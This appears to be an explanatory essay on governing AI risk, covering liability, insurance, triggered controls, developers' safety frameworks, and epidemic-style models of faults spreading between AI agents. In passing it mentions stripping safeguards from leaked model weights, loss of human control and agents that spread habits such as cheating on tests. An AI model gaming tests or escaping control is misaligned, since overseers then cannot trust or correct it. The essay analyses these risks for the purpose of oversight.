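Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Ball notes that malicious users with a copy can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer frequently can't monitor what they do with it. Detection, containment and revocation then all fail at once. The old model stays in circulation even if the developer corrects the next one.

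The fact that a harm is irreversible isn't enough to decide whether governments should act before it occurs. Road deaths are irreversible, yet governments allow driving, while requiring licences, enforcing speed limits and making careless drivers pay for the harm they cause. The decision depends partly on whether the prospect of paying makes people careful enough beforehand.

### When the threat of paying is enough

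A company that expects to pay compensation after harm occurs has a reason to prevent that harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell used four factors to assess when this incentive works better than a safety rule.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its product better than a regulator does, that favours liability, because the company can choose the right precaution for itself. AI developers usually know their systems better than regulators do. But a regulator that collects reports from many firms may see a pattern that no single firm can.

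Shavell's second factor is whether the company could pay for the harm in full. If it could not, liability gives it too little incentive to prevent the harm. The third is whether the company might escape being sued. Each victim may lose too little to sue, the harm may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to trace it to its source. All three situations are easy to imagine with agents, particularly where several firms' agents interact.

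The fourth factor is administrative cost, which favours liability. Courts spend money only on the cases that reach them, whereas a regulator must inspect careful and careless firms alike. The argument for remedy is therefore strong wherever most uses of agents are harmless.

A simple example shows how much the second and third factors matter. A company's product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so society should want the precaution. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it is worth, which makes its own expected loss only $10 million. Spending $50 million to save $10 million makes no financial sense, so the company leaves the risk in place.

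More generally, a company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

chance of harm × chance of having to pay × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller) > cost of the precaution

The table gives the left-hand side for companies of different sizes. The precaution still costs $50 million.

| Company's assets | Certain to have to pay | 40% chance of having to pay |
|---|---|---|
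| $1 billion | $10 million | $4 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $40 million |

Only the richest company has a clear reason to act, and only if it is certain to have to pay. A judge can't fix this by awarding more, because, as Bauer summarizes Shavell's later work, the real limit on liability is the capital that claimants can reach. Companies can also arrange their finances to put assets out of reach.

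The example leaves out managers who would be ashamed to cause a disaster or afraid of losing their jobs. It also doesn't describe Google, which could pay $10 billion, but it is a fairly good description of a startup that deploys a powerful agent.

Shavell thought that neither regulation nor liability was adequate alone for many serious risks, and in a companion paper of the same year he showed why they work well together. A regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes companies that can pay damages to exceed it.

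Recent European law tries to fix the third factor. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in February 2025. According to Bauer, a revised Product Liability Directive remains, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. It gives claimants rights to disclosure and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology is too complex for ordinary proof. This should make cases easier to win, but a claimant still can't collect from a company with no money.

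Ball proposes nearly the opposite. Developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. By Shavell's reasoning, this exchange is worthwhile only if the private standard prevents at least as much harm as the threat of those lawsuits would have.

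### Character.AI

Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. The case went through nearly every stage of legal remedy, but it provides no evidence of how fast an agent does damage, because the chatbots only converse.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that he had suffered a mental breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and in 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss her negligence and product liability claims. According to SoftwareSeni, a technology company's website, the court reasoned that a conversational AI can plausibly owe minors a duty of care. Other families sued too, including the parents of Juliana Peralta,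 a Colorado girl who had also died.

Supporters of remedy can fairly point out that the court needed no new AI law to reach this position. The Federal Trade Commission also used existing powers in September 2025, when it ordered Character Technologies and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. That November, 21 months after Setzer's death, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Nobody can say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits, because regulators, parents and the press were all pushing for it.

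Detection seems to have been the weakest step. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first US state to sue over harm from a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the complaint cites a girl who mentioned an intention to kill herself more than 50 times without anyone alerting her parents or connecting her with professional help. If that is right, the company's own records contained the signs, and faster courts would not have helped her.

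The families agreed to settle their cases one day before Kentucky sued. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement in Garcia's case covered the company, its two founders and Google. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled too. The court documents disclosed no terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says the parties in Garcia's case had 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit. Google's involvement may have mattered a great deal, since it could certainly pay.

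Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were not the only cause. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. According to figures relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million.

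An auction followed in December. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for some of Character.AI's legal claims. Both sales need approval from the court, which has set a hearing for December 7 and 8.

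The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, in the words of *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms doesn't take over the old company's debts to people it harmed. Anyone with an unpaid claim must normally seek payment from the sale proceeds, and usually ranks behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The company lists more than 200 creditors. When it announced the auction result, it did not mention any payment to people who had sued it.

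Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. By December 2026 the winning bids came to about $52 million, enough to cover roughly six months of losses at its August rate. This adds timing to Shavell's second factor, because a company must be able to pay when the claim falls due, which may be years after the harm. In a young industry where companies lose money quickly, delay can reduce the compensation claimants receive.

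Users' conversations are another problem that money can't solve. Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale, and that they count more than 21 million American accounts in the company's data, 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer, but withholding that data does not remove anything the models have already learned from it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the models themselves may derive from data the company had no right to collect, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how they were built.

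### Whether insurance can repair the gap

Insurance could help when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, because the insurer can still pay. It might also make companies more careful.

Suppose the law makes the company with $1 billion in assets buy insurance for the full $10 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $100 million a year if the 1% risk is annual. The precaution cuts the premium to zero. The company saves $100 million by spending $50 million, so it takes the precaution.

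The company would not buy the policy unless the law required it, because it would be paying $100 million to cover a disaster in which its own expected loss is $10 million. The insurer must also be able to check that the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and insurance then makes companies less careful because they no longer risk losing even the $1 billion. Economists call this moral hazard.

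*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can counter moral hazard, where a company takes less care because it is insured. They can leave the company to bear part of each loss, price each policy individually, monitor the company's behaviour, and refuse cover to firms without certain safety practices. Insurers have sometimes done all this well, but they have also sometimes charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, or helped clients hide information.

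Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most when disasters hit people who are not the company's customers, because bystanders cannot influence the company by abandoning its product. For advanced AI, Trout therefore favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet this requirement by setting up its own private insurer, because it would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

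The market is not producing this arrangement on its own. Tran reports that major insurers are testing policies for financial losses from chatbot errors, where victims are easy to identify and damage is easy to count. Insurers treat larger risks differently. New insurance exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and Bauer models them as leaving providers with only their own capital to back their promises.

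Insurers may have good reason to be wary. They set prices from past claims, and there are none for a kind of disaster that has never happened. They also depend on most customers not making a claim in any given year, but if many customers rely on the same model, one fault could lead them all to claim at once.

Governments have helped cover losses from comparable risks. Tran points to nuclear power, where the state sometimes covers losses above what private insurers will bear, and to public funds for people injured by vaccines. But Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite AI companies in the same way. Vaccination protects even people who never paid for it, while many commercial AI products offer the public no similar benefit.

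## The case for preparing now and acting at agreed triggers

Insurance and lawsuits give little protection against a kind of disaster that has never happened, and strict limits imposed years ahead may guard against the wrong thing. Supporters of a middle position therefore want governments and companies to build expertise, legal powers and technical controls now, while that is fairly cheap. Costly measures, such as halting the training of a model, would be taken only when evidence defined in advance appears.

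### The parts of a triggered control

A triggered control needs something to measure, a threshold, an agreed action, someone with the authority to order it, and enough time to carry it out. Any one of these can fail while the others work. For example, if the retailer plans to freeze payments whenever refunds double, its count might leave out refunds paid as store credit, or the only manager allowed to order the freeze might be asleep.

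Even when every part works, the control succeeds only if

time from threshold to serious harm > time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to take effect

Suppose an AI developer tests its newest model for hacking skill every three months. After a worrying result, it needs one month to decide what to do and five months to build safeguards. A model might cross the threshold the day after a test, so the safeguards could be ready as late as nine months after the crossing. If serious attacks become possible six months after the crossing, the safeguards will be three months late even though everyone followed the plan.

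Testing every month would cut the nine months to seven, which is still too long. Building the safeguards beforehand would cut them to four. The developer could also get an earlier warning by setting a lower threshold, but it would then sometimes hold back models that were never going to be dangerous. Preparing early avoids this problem, although some of the work may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Preparation that takes years

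The slowest part of government action is usually building an institution that can act. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) starts from four assumptions. First, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do, or what its risks and benefits will be. Third, any technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight. Fourth, governments will take years to become capable of providing that oversight, because they must recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write powers that are both flexible and lawful. A government that begins only when the risks are unmistakable will probably finish too late.

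Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now and postpone most substantive limits on AI. Governments would require reports from developers of the most advanced systems, protect whistleblowers, and share information with close allies. They would also build the capacity to test models before release, publish voluntary standards for securing model weights, and write legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute.

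They defend this plan against critics on both sides. They answer those who would leave AI to the market by arguing that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and that a government that suddenly has to regulate is likely to do it harshly or badly. They concede, though, that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier energy in use. They answer those who want strict rules now with the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

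The argument about lead times is strong because it holds for many dangers and possible arrival dates. Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. That is harder to accept because, by their own account, expertise is scarce, and a larger budget does not quickly produce more experts.

A bigger gap is that they would have governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". People who disagree about AI today may well disagree about whether the need has become clear. Even a government with excellent laboratories could spend years arguing over their results. An agreed threshold is meant to settle that argument beforehand.

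### Small steps and sudden jumps

A threshold gives useful warning only if AI systems pass through a stage that is worrying but not yet disastrous. Google DeepMind assumes they will. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. They accept that developers can't wait to observe severe harm before deciding how to prevent it, but they think some dangers can be left for later, including new risks from systems far beyond human ability.

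The deferral is justified by an assumption called approximate continuity, which holds that if the inputs to AI, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually, general capabilities will not make large jumps. Developers can therefore plan for what might plausibly emerge over the next few increases in scale, test those plans on real models, and revise them before scaling further. Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which misuse becomes possible, and can use forecasts of when a model will reach them to decide when to start work on safeguards.

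Small steps in AI capability can still come quickly. Shah and colleagues explicitly don't assume any limit on progress per month, because AI that automates research could speed up its own development and leave people very little time to react. A company that plans two generations of models ahead has a year to prepare if a new generation arrives every six months, but only four months if one arrives every two months, even though each step is no larger. They therefore favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing training methods, and letting AI do more of the safety work.

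The case for deferral fails if capabilities jump. A system that goes from harmless to dangerous in one step crosses the warning threshold and the danger level together, which leaves no time to respond, however thorough the preparation. Only controls already in force would help, such as narrow permissions and spending caps. Shah and colleagues agree that a single leap from today's chatbots to AI that could replace all human work would very likely bring a major problem nobody had foreseen.

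Their assumption also concerns *general* capability. A particular skill might still improve abruptly, for example when somebody finds a better way to use an existing model. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 made an exception for this. Its testers had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after a model's main training. The exception was reasonable, because no test can rule out every future invention, but it means that a model could pass and then become dangerous without any change to its weights. Tests before release also have known weaknesses, so there is real reason to doubt that they would catch a sudden improvement in time.

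### The adaptation buffer

Some dangers come with a natural delay between the first sign and the widespread threat. The most advanced models are expensive to train and usually private at first, but the cost of matching any given level of ability then falls quickly. In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

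Preparation often has little to do with AI itself. Toner gives examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity, though she says she isn't an expert in either field. Before hacking tools spread, a government could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage software firms to build new defences into common products, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Before models that help people make pathogens become widely available, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

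She rejects the alternative of keeping such models out of dangerous hands indefinitely. That could work for nuclear weapons because the materials stayed rare. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

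The length of the buffer depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill costs $100 million at first, and that the skill becomes widely available once the cost reaches $100,000. That is a thousandfold fall, or about ten halvings. Defenders have about five years if the cost halves every six months, and about two and a half if it halves every three. They can lose whatever time remains if a developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

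Toner thinks people can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying open releases and by recognising dangerous skills earlier. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work could mark the start of the buffer before any criminal has used one. In her view, the buffer had already started by April 2025 for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive together, and that a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also excludes the danger that people lose control of an AI system altogether. An adaptation buffer begins when the most advanced developer builds a capability and ends when others get it, so it provides no time to adapt if the first system is itself the danger.

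### What a ceiling on danger would require

Governments could instead try to slow the developers of the most advanced systems until safety research catches up. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government cap that risk at, for example, 1% a month. A country that slows its own companies risks losing its lead, so it will also want to limit the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both limits.

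Gan considers the period from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. A laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Its monthly danger is

(danger of running the current model + danger per unit of advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

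Slowing down lowers the monthly risk from advancing, but the total risk from advancing over the course of development stays the same, and the laboratory runs each dangerous model for longer. Extra time therefore reduces risk mainly by letting the laboratory build safety knowledge. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

Gan bases the numbers on judgements from the AI Futures Project. In these, development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a year's delay is tolerable, which makes 30 months in all. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research to match the forecasters' guess that outside risk assessment with a government cap would cut the 75% to 40%.

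Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. To bring it within the limit, the laboratory must halve the danger 5.8 times. If it uses all its computing power for safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times the value Gan chose, 30 months is not enough, and the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any rule.

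That calculation leaves no computing power for building the model, so Gan describes a policy that allows for both safety research and development. For the first year, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes one-eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratory puts the rest into safety.

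| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, relative to Gan's value | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes, if customers give up 13% of the value of five years' services |
| 1.00 | Yes, if customers give up 4.1% |

With productivity at 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 13% is more severe than it sounds because customers receive nothing during the 30 months of development.

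The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. At full speed, the industry's danger passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. A pause that begins after the ceiling is passed can't undo the breach. If it begins after about month 16 and the laboratory puts no extra effort into safety, it makes matters worse, because a very dangerous model keeps running and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to reduce. However, if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9, though the gain over starting immediately is only about three percentage points.

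The 75% figure is one group's judgement, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Rescaling the danger does not change the productivity limits, but only because the ceiling is rescaled too. The conclusion that early research works well depends more on whether knowledge carries over from weak models to strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than the value Gan chose. Gan also assumes that laboratories obey and that regulators can tell safety research from capability research.

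The most serious difficulty is measuring the risk. A monthly ceiling is a triggered control whose threshold is a probability of catastrophe, which assessors cannot measure directly and would have to estimate from tests and argument. Even if the ceiling were perfectly enforced, an industry that stayed exactly at Gan's limit for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe.

### Developers' safety frameworks

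Companies have tried a simpler version since 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first written that September, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated level of ability, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic describes the policy as an attempt to address risks that did not exist when it was written but could emerge quickly.

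The May 2025 version dealt sensibly with uncertainty. Staff first ran quick tests to see whether a model needed a full assessment. If the full assessment could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it and add protections. A company that waits for proof of danger would continue without them.

The agreed action proved less durable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which has a table of thresholds and the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have, and separately sets out what the company itself plans to do. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on every developer and one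 that stops alone may do little to reduce it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change abandons earlier promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment to stop is tested only when the company has strong reasons to continue. Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests, could order a pause, and could rewrite the policy. A voluntary framework can still push staff to finish safeguards on time, but it gives outsiders little assurance that the company will take the agreed action.

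### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down later that year. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. On November 30, he announced two measures.

The first was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the next generation required better security for its weights and better alignment. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays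 Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

The second measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, meant as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

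The waiting period is an unusually robust triggered control because its trigger is the end of a training run. Nobody has to detect a dangerous skill first, although someone must still judge whether the model advances the frontier. The training delay is closer to an ordinary preventive control, because the company raised its standard and then waited to meet it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures gain. The project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress that would have gone into the model still happens.

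A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. The table shows the median delays if companies observed a waiting period throughout the rapid phase of development. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's takeoff model.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
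|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | about 2 months later | about 5 months later | not given |

Lifland gives a single range for 60 to 90 days, and the table shows the lower end of that range for 60 days and the upper end for 90. Gould and Bostock say the effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two.

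Two or three days is a small gain if the purpose is to give society time to adapt, but that is a weaker objection to the purpose Anthropic stated. Engineers who need six weeks to secure a building still get six weeks, and nobody can steal the new model's weights before they exist. For that purpose, whether the company uses the time well matters more than when a rival reaches the same level.

Critics doubt that such modest steps match the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver ought to stop. If nobody can tell where the danger begins, a trigger that depends on detecting it is useless, and the sensible choice is a limit that applies regardless.

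### Evaluators inside the companies, and who can order a stop

Letting outsiders monitor a company's triggers can make them more credible. Dario Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with roughly the access of an employee. In October 2026, the company announced such access for six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

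Embedded evaluators can check whether a safeguard operates as the company describes, and they may see a worrying result months before a public report would mention it, which shortens the time to notice. Because evaluators can't order a company to stop training, the time to decide gets shorter only if somebody with authority acts on what they find.

Amodei therefore wants legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training or internally using a new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He also wants existing liability rules to stay in force. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. This conflicts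 with Ball's proposal to exchange oversight for legal protection.

Lifland supports most of this but disagrees about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei favours holding back models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. He thinks the science of assessing risk is so immature that contested judgements about whether a model is too dangerous are unavoidable. Computing power is easier to measure. But Gan's model shows that a fixed cap sets the pace of development, while the danger still depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

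Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time the action needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a response started by even a perfectly timed domestic trigger could not finish before a rival caught up.

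## How fast problems spread among AI agents, and what delay costs

Whether a response finishes in time depends on how much the problem grows while people prepare the response. The retailer's duplicate refunds mounted steadily, but the damage from a fault that spreads between agents may double every day. Epidemiologists have formulas for when people can still stop such growth after the first cases appear, and for what share of a population they must vaccinate to prevent it. These formulas make the comparison between vaccines and early controls for AI quantitative.

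For AI agents, a "case" is an agent that has picked up a fault or bad habit, such as cheating on its tests, and can pass it on through messages, shared files or unfinished work.

### Doubling time and the cost of delay

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further cases that one case causes in a population with no protection. If R is 2.5, ten cases cause 25 more, which in turn cause more than 60. If R is below 1, each round of cases is smaller than the last and the problem dies out.

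How quickly this happens also depends on the generation time, which is the average interval between one agent picking up the fault and passing it to another. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give an approximate formula for how long cases take to double:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation time ÷ (R − 1)

With an R of 2.5 and a generation time of three days, cases double about every 1.4 days. Agents that message each other constantly might have the same R but a generation time of three minutes, so cases would double in under 90 seconds. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues distinguish the strength of an outbreak, measured by R, from its speed in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*. Two outbreaks of equal strength can leave very different amounts of time to respond.

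While growth is exponential, a delay D multiplies the number of cases by

2^(D ÷ T)

where T is the doubling time. If cases double daily, one case becomes 8 after three days, 32 after five and 1,024 after ten. Cutting the delay from ten days to five therefore prevents about 97% of the cases. For the retailer whose agent made 50 wrong payments a day, halving the delay would only have halved the loss.

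Slowing the spread can limit harm as much as responding faster. If limits on contact between agents make cases double every two days instead of every day, a ten-day delay turns one case into 32, the same number as a five-day delay without the limits. A preventive control that can't stop a problem may still slow it enough for a remedial control to succeed.

The formula fails once a large share of agents are affected, because fewer are left to affect. A firm with 500 agents, for example, cannot have 1,024 cases. At that stage, further delay adds few new cases, but the existing ones continue to do damage.

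Starting a control early helps only if the control can work. *An approach to and web-based tool for infectious disease outbreak intervention analysis* simulates outbreaks of measles, norovirus and influenza, and finds that a control's start date affects the outcome more than its effectiveness does. But none of the controls made much difference in the vast majority of the simulated measles outbreaks.

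### When stopping visible cases is enough

Fraser and colleagues worked out when people can end an outbreak just by isolating cases as they become visible. Let θ (theta) be the share of spread that happens before a case is visible. Each case would cause R others in total, and R × θ of them come too early for anyone to prevent. Isolation that is immediate and perfect prevents all the rest. The outbreak then shrinks if

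R × θ < 1, which is the same as θ < 1/R

People must stop each case before it has caused, on average, one more. This requires θ to be below 40% if R is 2.5, and below 4.8% if R is 21. Fraser and colleagues give 21 as the upper bound of R for pandemic influenza, based on a 1978 outbreak at a boys' boarding school.

| Disease | Estimated R | Spread before symptoms (θ) | Limit for isolation alone (1/R) |
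|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | 25% to 50% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0% to 20% | 10% to 25% |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | 4.8% if R is 21 |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | 20% if R is 5 |

Health authorities contained SARS in 2003 even though they acted only after the first visible cases. HIV's R, the average number of people each case infects, is not much higher, and the disease develops over years. Yet isolating visible cases would have done little against HIV, because people pass on the virus long before they fall ill. So waiting for visible harm can still work, unless too much of the spread happens before the harm appears.

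Isolating people with symptoms would not have been enough to control COVID-19. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* attributes about half of all spread to people without symptoms, most of whom developed them later. Even if everyone with symptoms had been isolated immediately, an outbreak with no other controls would still have infected more than a quarter of the population on average.

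An organisation's θ depends on how fast it responds as well as on the problem. Any delay between noticing a case and isolating it raises θ, because the problem keeps spreading in the meantime. Suppose an affected agent passes on its fault at a steady rate for ten days unless somebody stops it. Somebody must stop it within four days if R is 2.5, and within about 11 hours if R is 21. The retailer took eight days to withdraw its agent's permission to pay, which would have been too slow for either value of R. Later cases should take less time, though, because engineers already know the cause and staff need only find each affected agent and switch it off.

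Isolation also has to be thorough. With an R of 2.5 and a θ of 20%, each case causes 0.5 others on average if isolation is perfect. If isolation prevents only three-quarters of the later spread, each case causes one other and the outbreak no longer shrinks.

When θ is too high, responders can also trace the agents that a known case has contacted and isolate them before they show any sign of trouble. Fraser and colleagues find that tracing can cut transmission up to fourfold when isolation is already more than 90% effective. It works poorly when the generation time is short, because contacts have often passed the disease on before anyone reaches them. Tracing can be faster among agents than among people, because a program can list an agent's contacts in seconds if the firm has logged every message and file transfer. Without those logs, the firm can neither trace contacts nor estimate θ.

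Estimates of θ can mislead if they are made late in an outbreak. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* explains that better control of visible cases raises the share of spread that comes from invisible ones. Suppose each case causes 0.5 others before it is visible and 2 afterwards, so R is 2.5 and θ is 20%. Isolation then cuts the 2 to 0.3. Each case now causes 0.8 others, so the outbreak is shrinking, but θ has risen to about 63%. Anyone who multiplied this new θ by the original R would wrongly conclude that isolation was failing.

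### How many agents a vaccine must cover

A vaccine reduces the number of agents that a case can affect. If it reaches a share c of them and works in a share E, then each case causes R × (1 − c × E) others. For that number to be below 1, coverage must satisfy

c > (1 − 1/R) ÷ E

If R is 2.5 and a vaccine is 85% effective, more than 71% of agents must have it to stop the spread. If R is 21, the formula gives 112%, so that vaccine alone cannot stop the spread. Even if every agent has it, it can stop only problems with an R below about 6.7.

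The vaccine is still worth having. Giving it to every agent reduces an R of 21 to about 3.2. If vaccinated agents' faults are just as easy to see, isolating visible cases then succeeds when θ is below 32%, compared with 4.8% without the vaccine. A preventive control that can't stop the spread by itself can therefore give people several times as long to apply a remedial one.

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) take the comparison literally in *Agent-Native Immune System*, defining an "agent vaccine" as a defence against a specified kind of attack or faulty behaviour. Some vaccines are rules or instructions, while others change the model's internal workings, which makes them harder to get around but also harder to build. Agents would share vaccines with one another. Shen and colleagues also propose tracking an "autoimmunity rate", which is how often a defence blocks something legitimate. Their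 proposal is a design, so it provides no value for E.

In experiments on ideas that spread from agent to agent, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026, *Mind Viruses*) found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave near-total immunity. If other problems were as easy to prevent, protecting just over 60% of agents would be enough to stop them spreading at an R of 2.5. The ideas sometimes changed as agents retold them, so a filter that looks for the original wording could miss later versions. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present risk real but limited.

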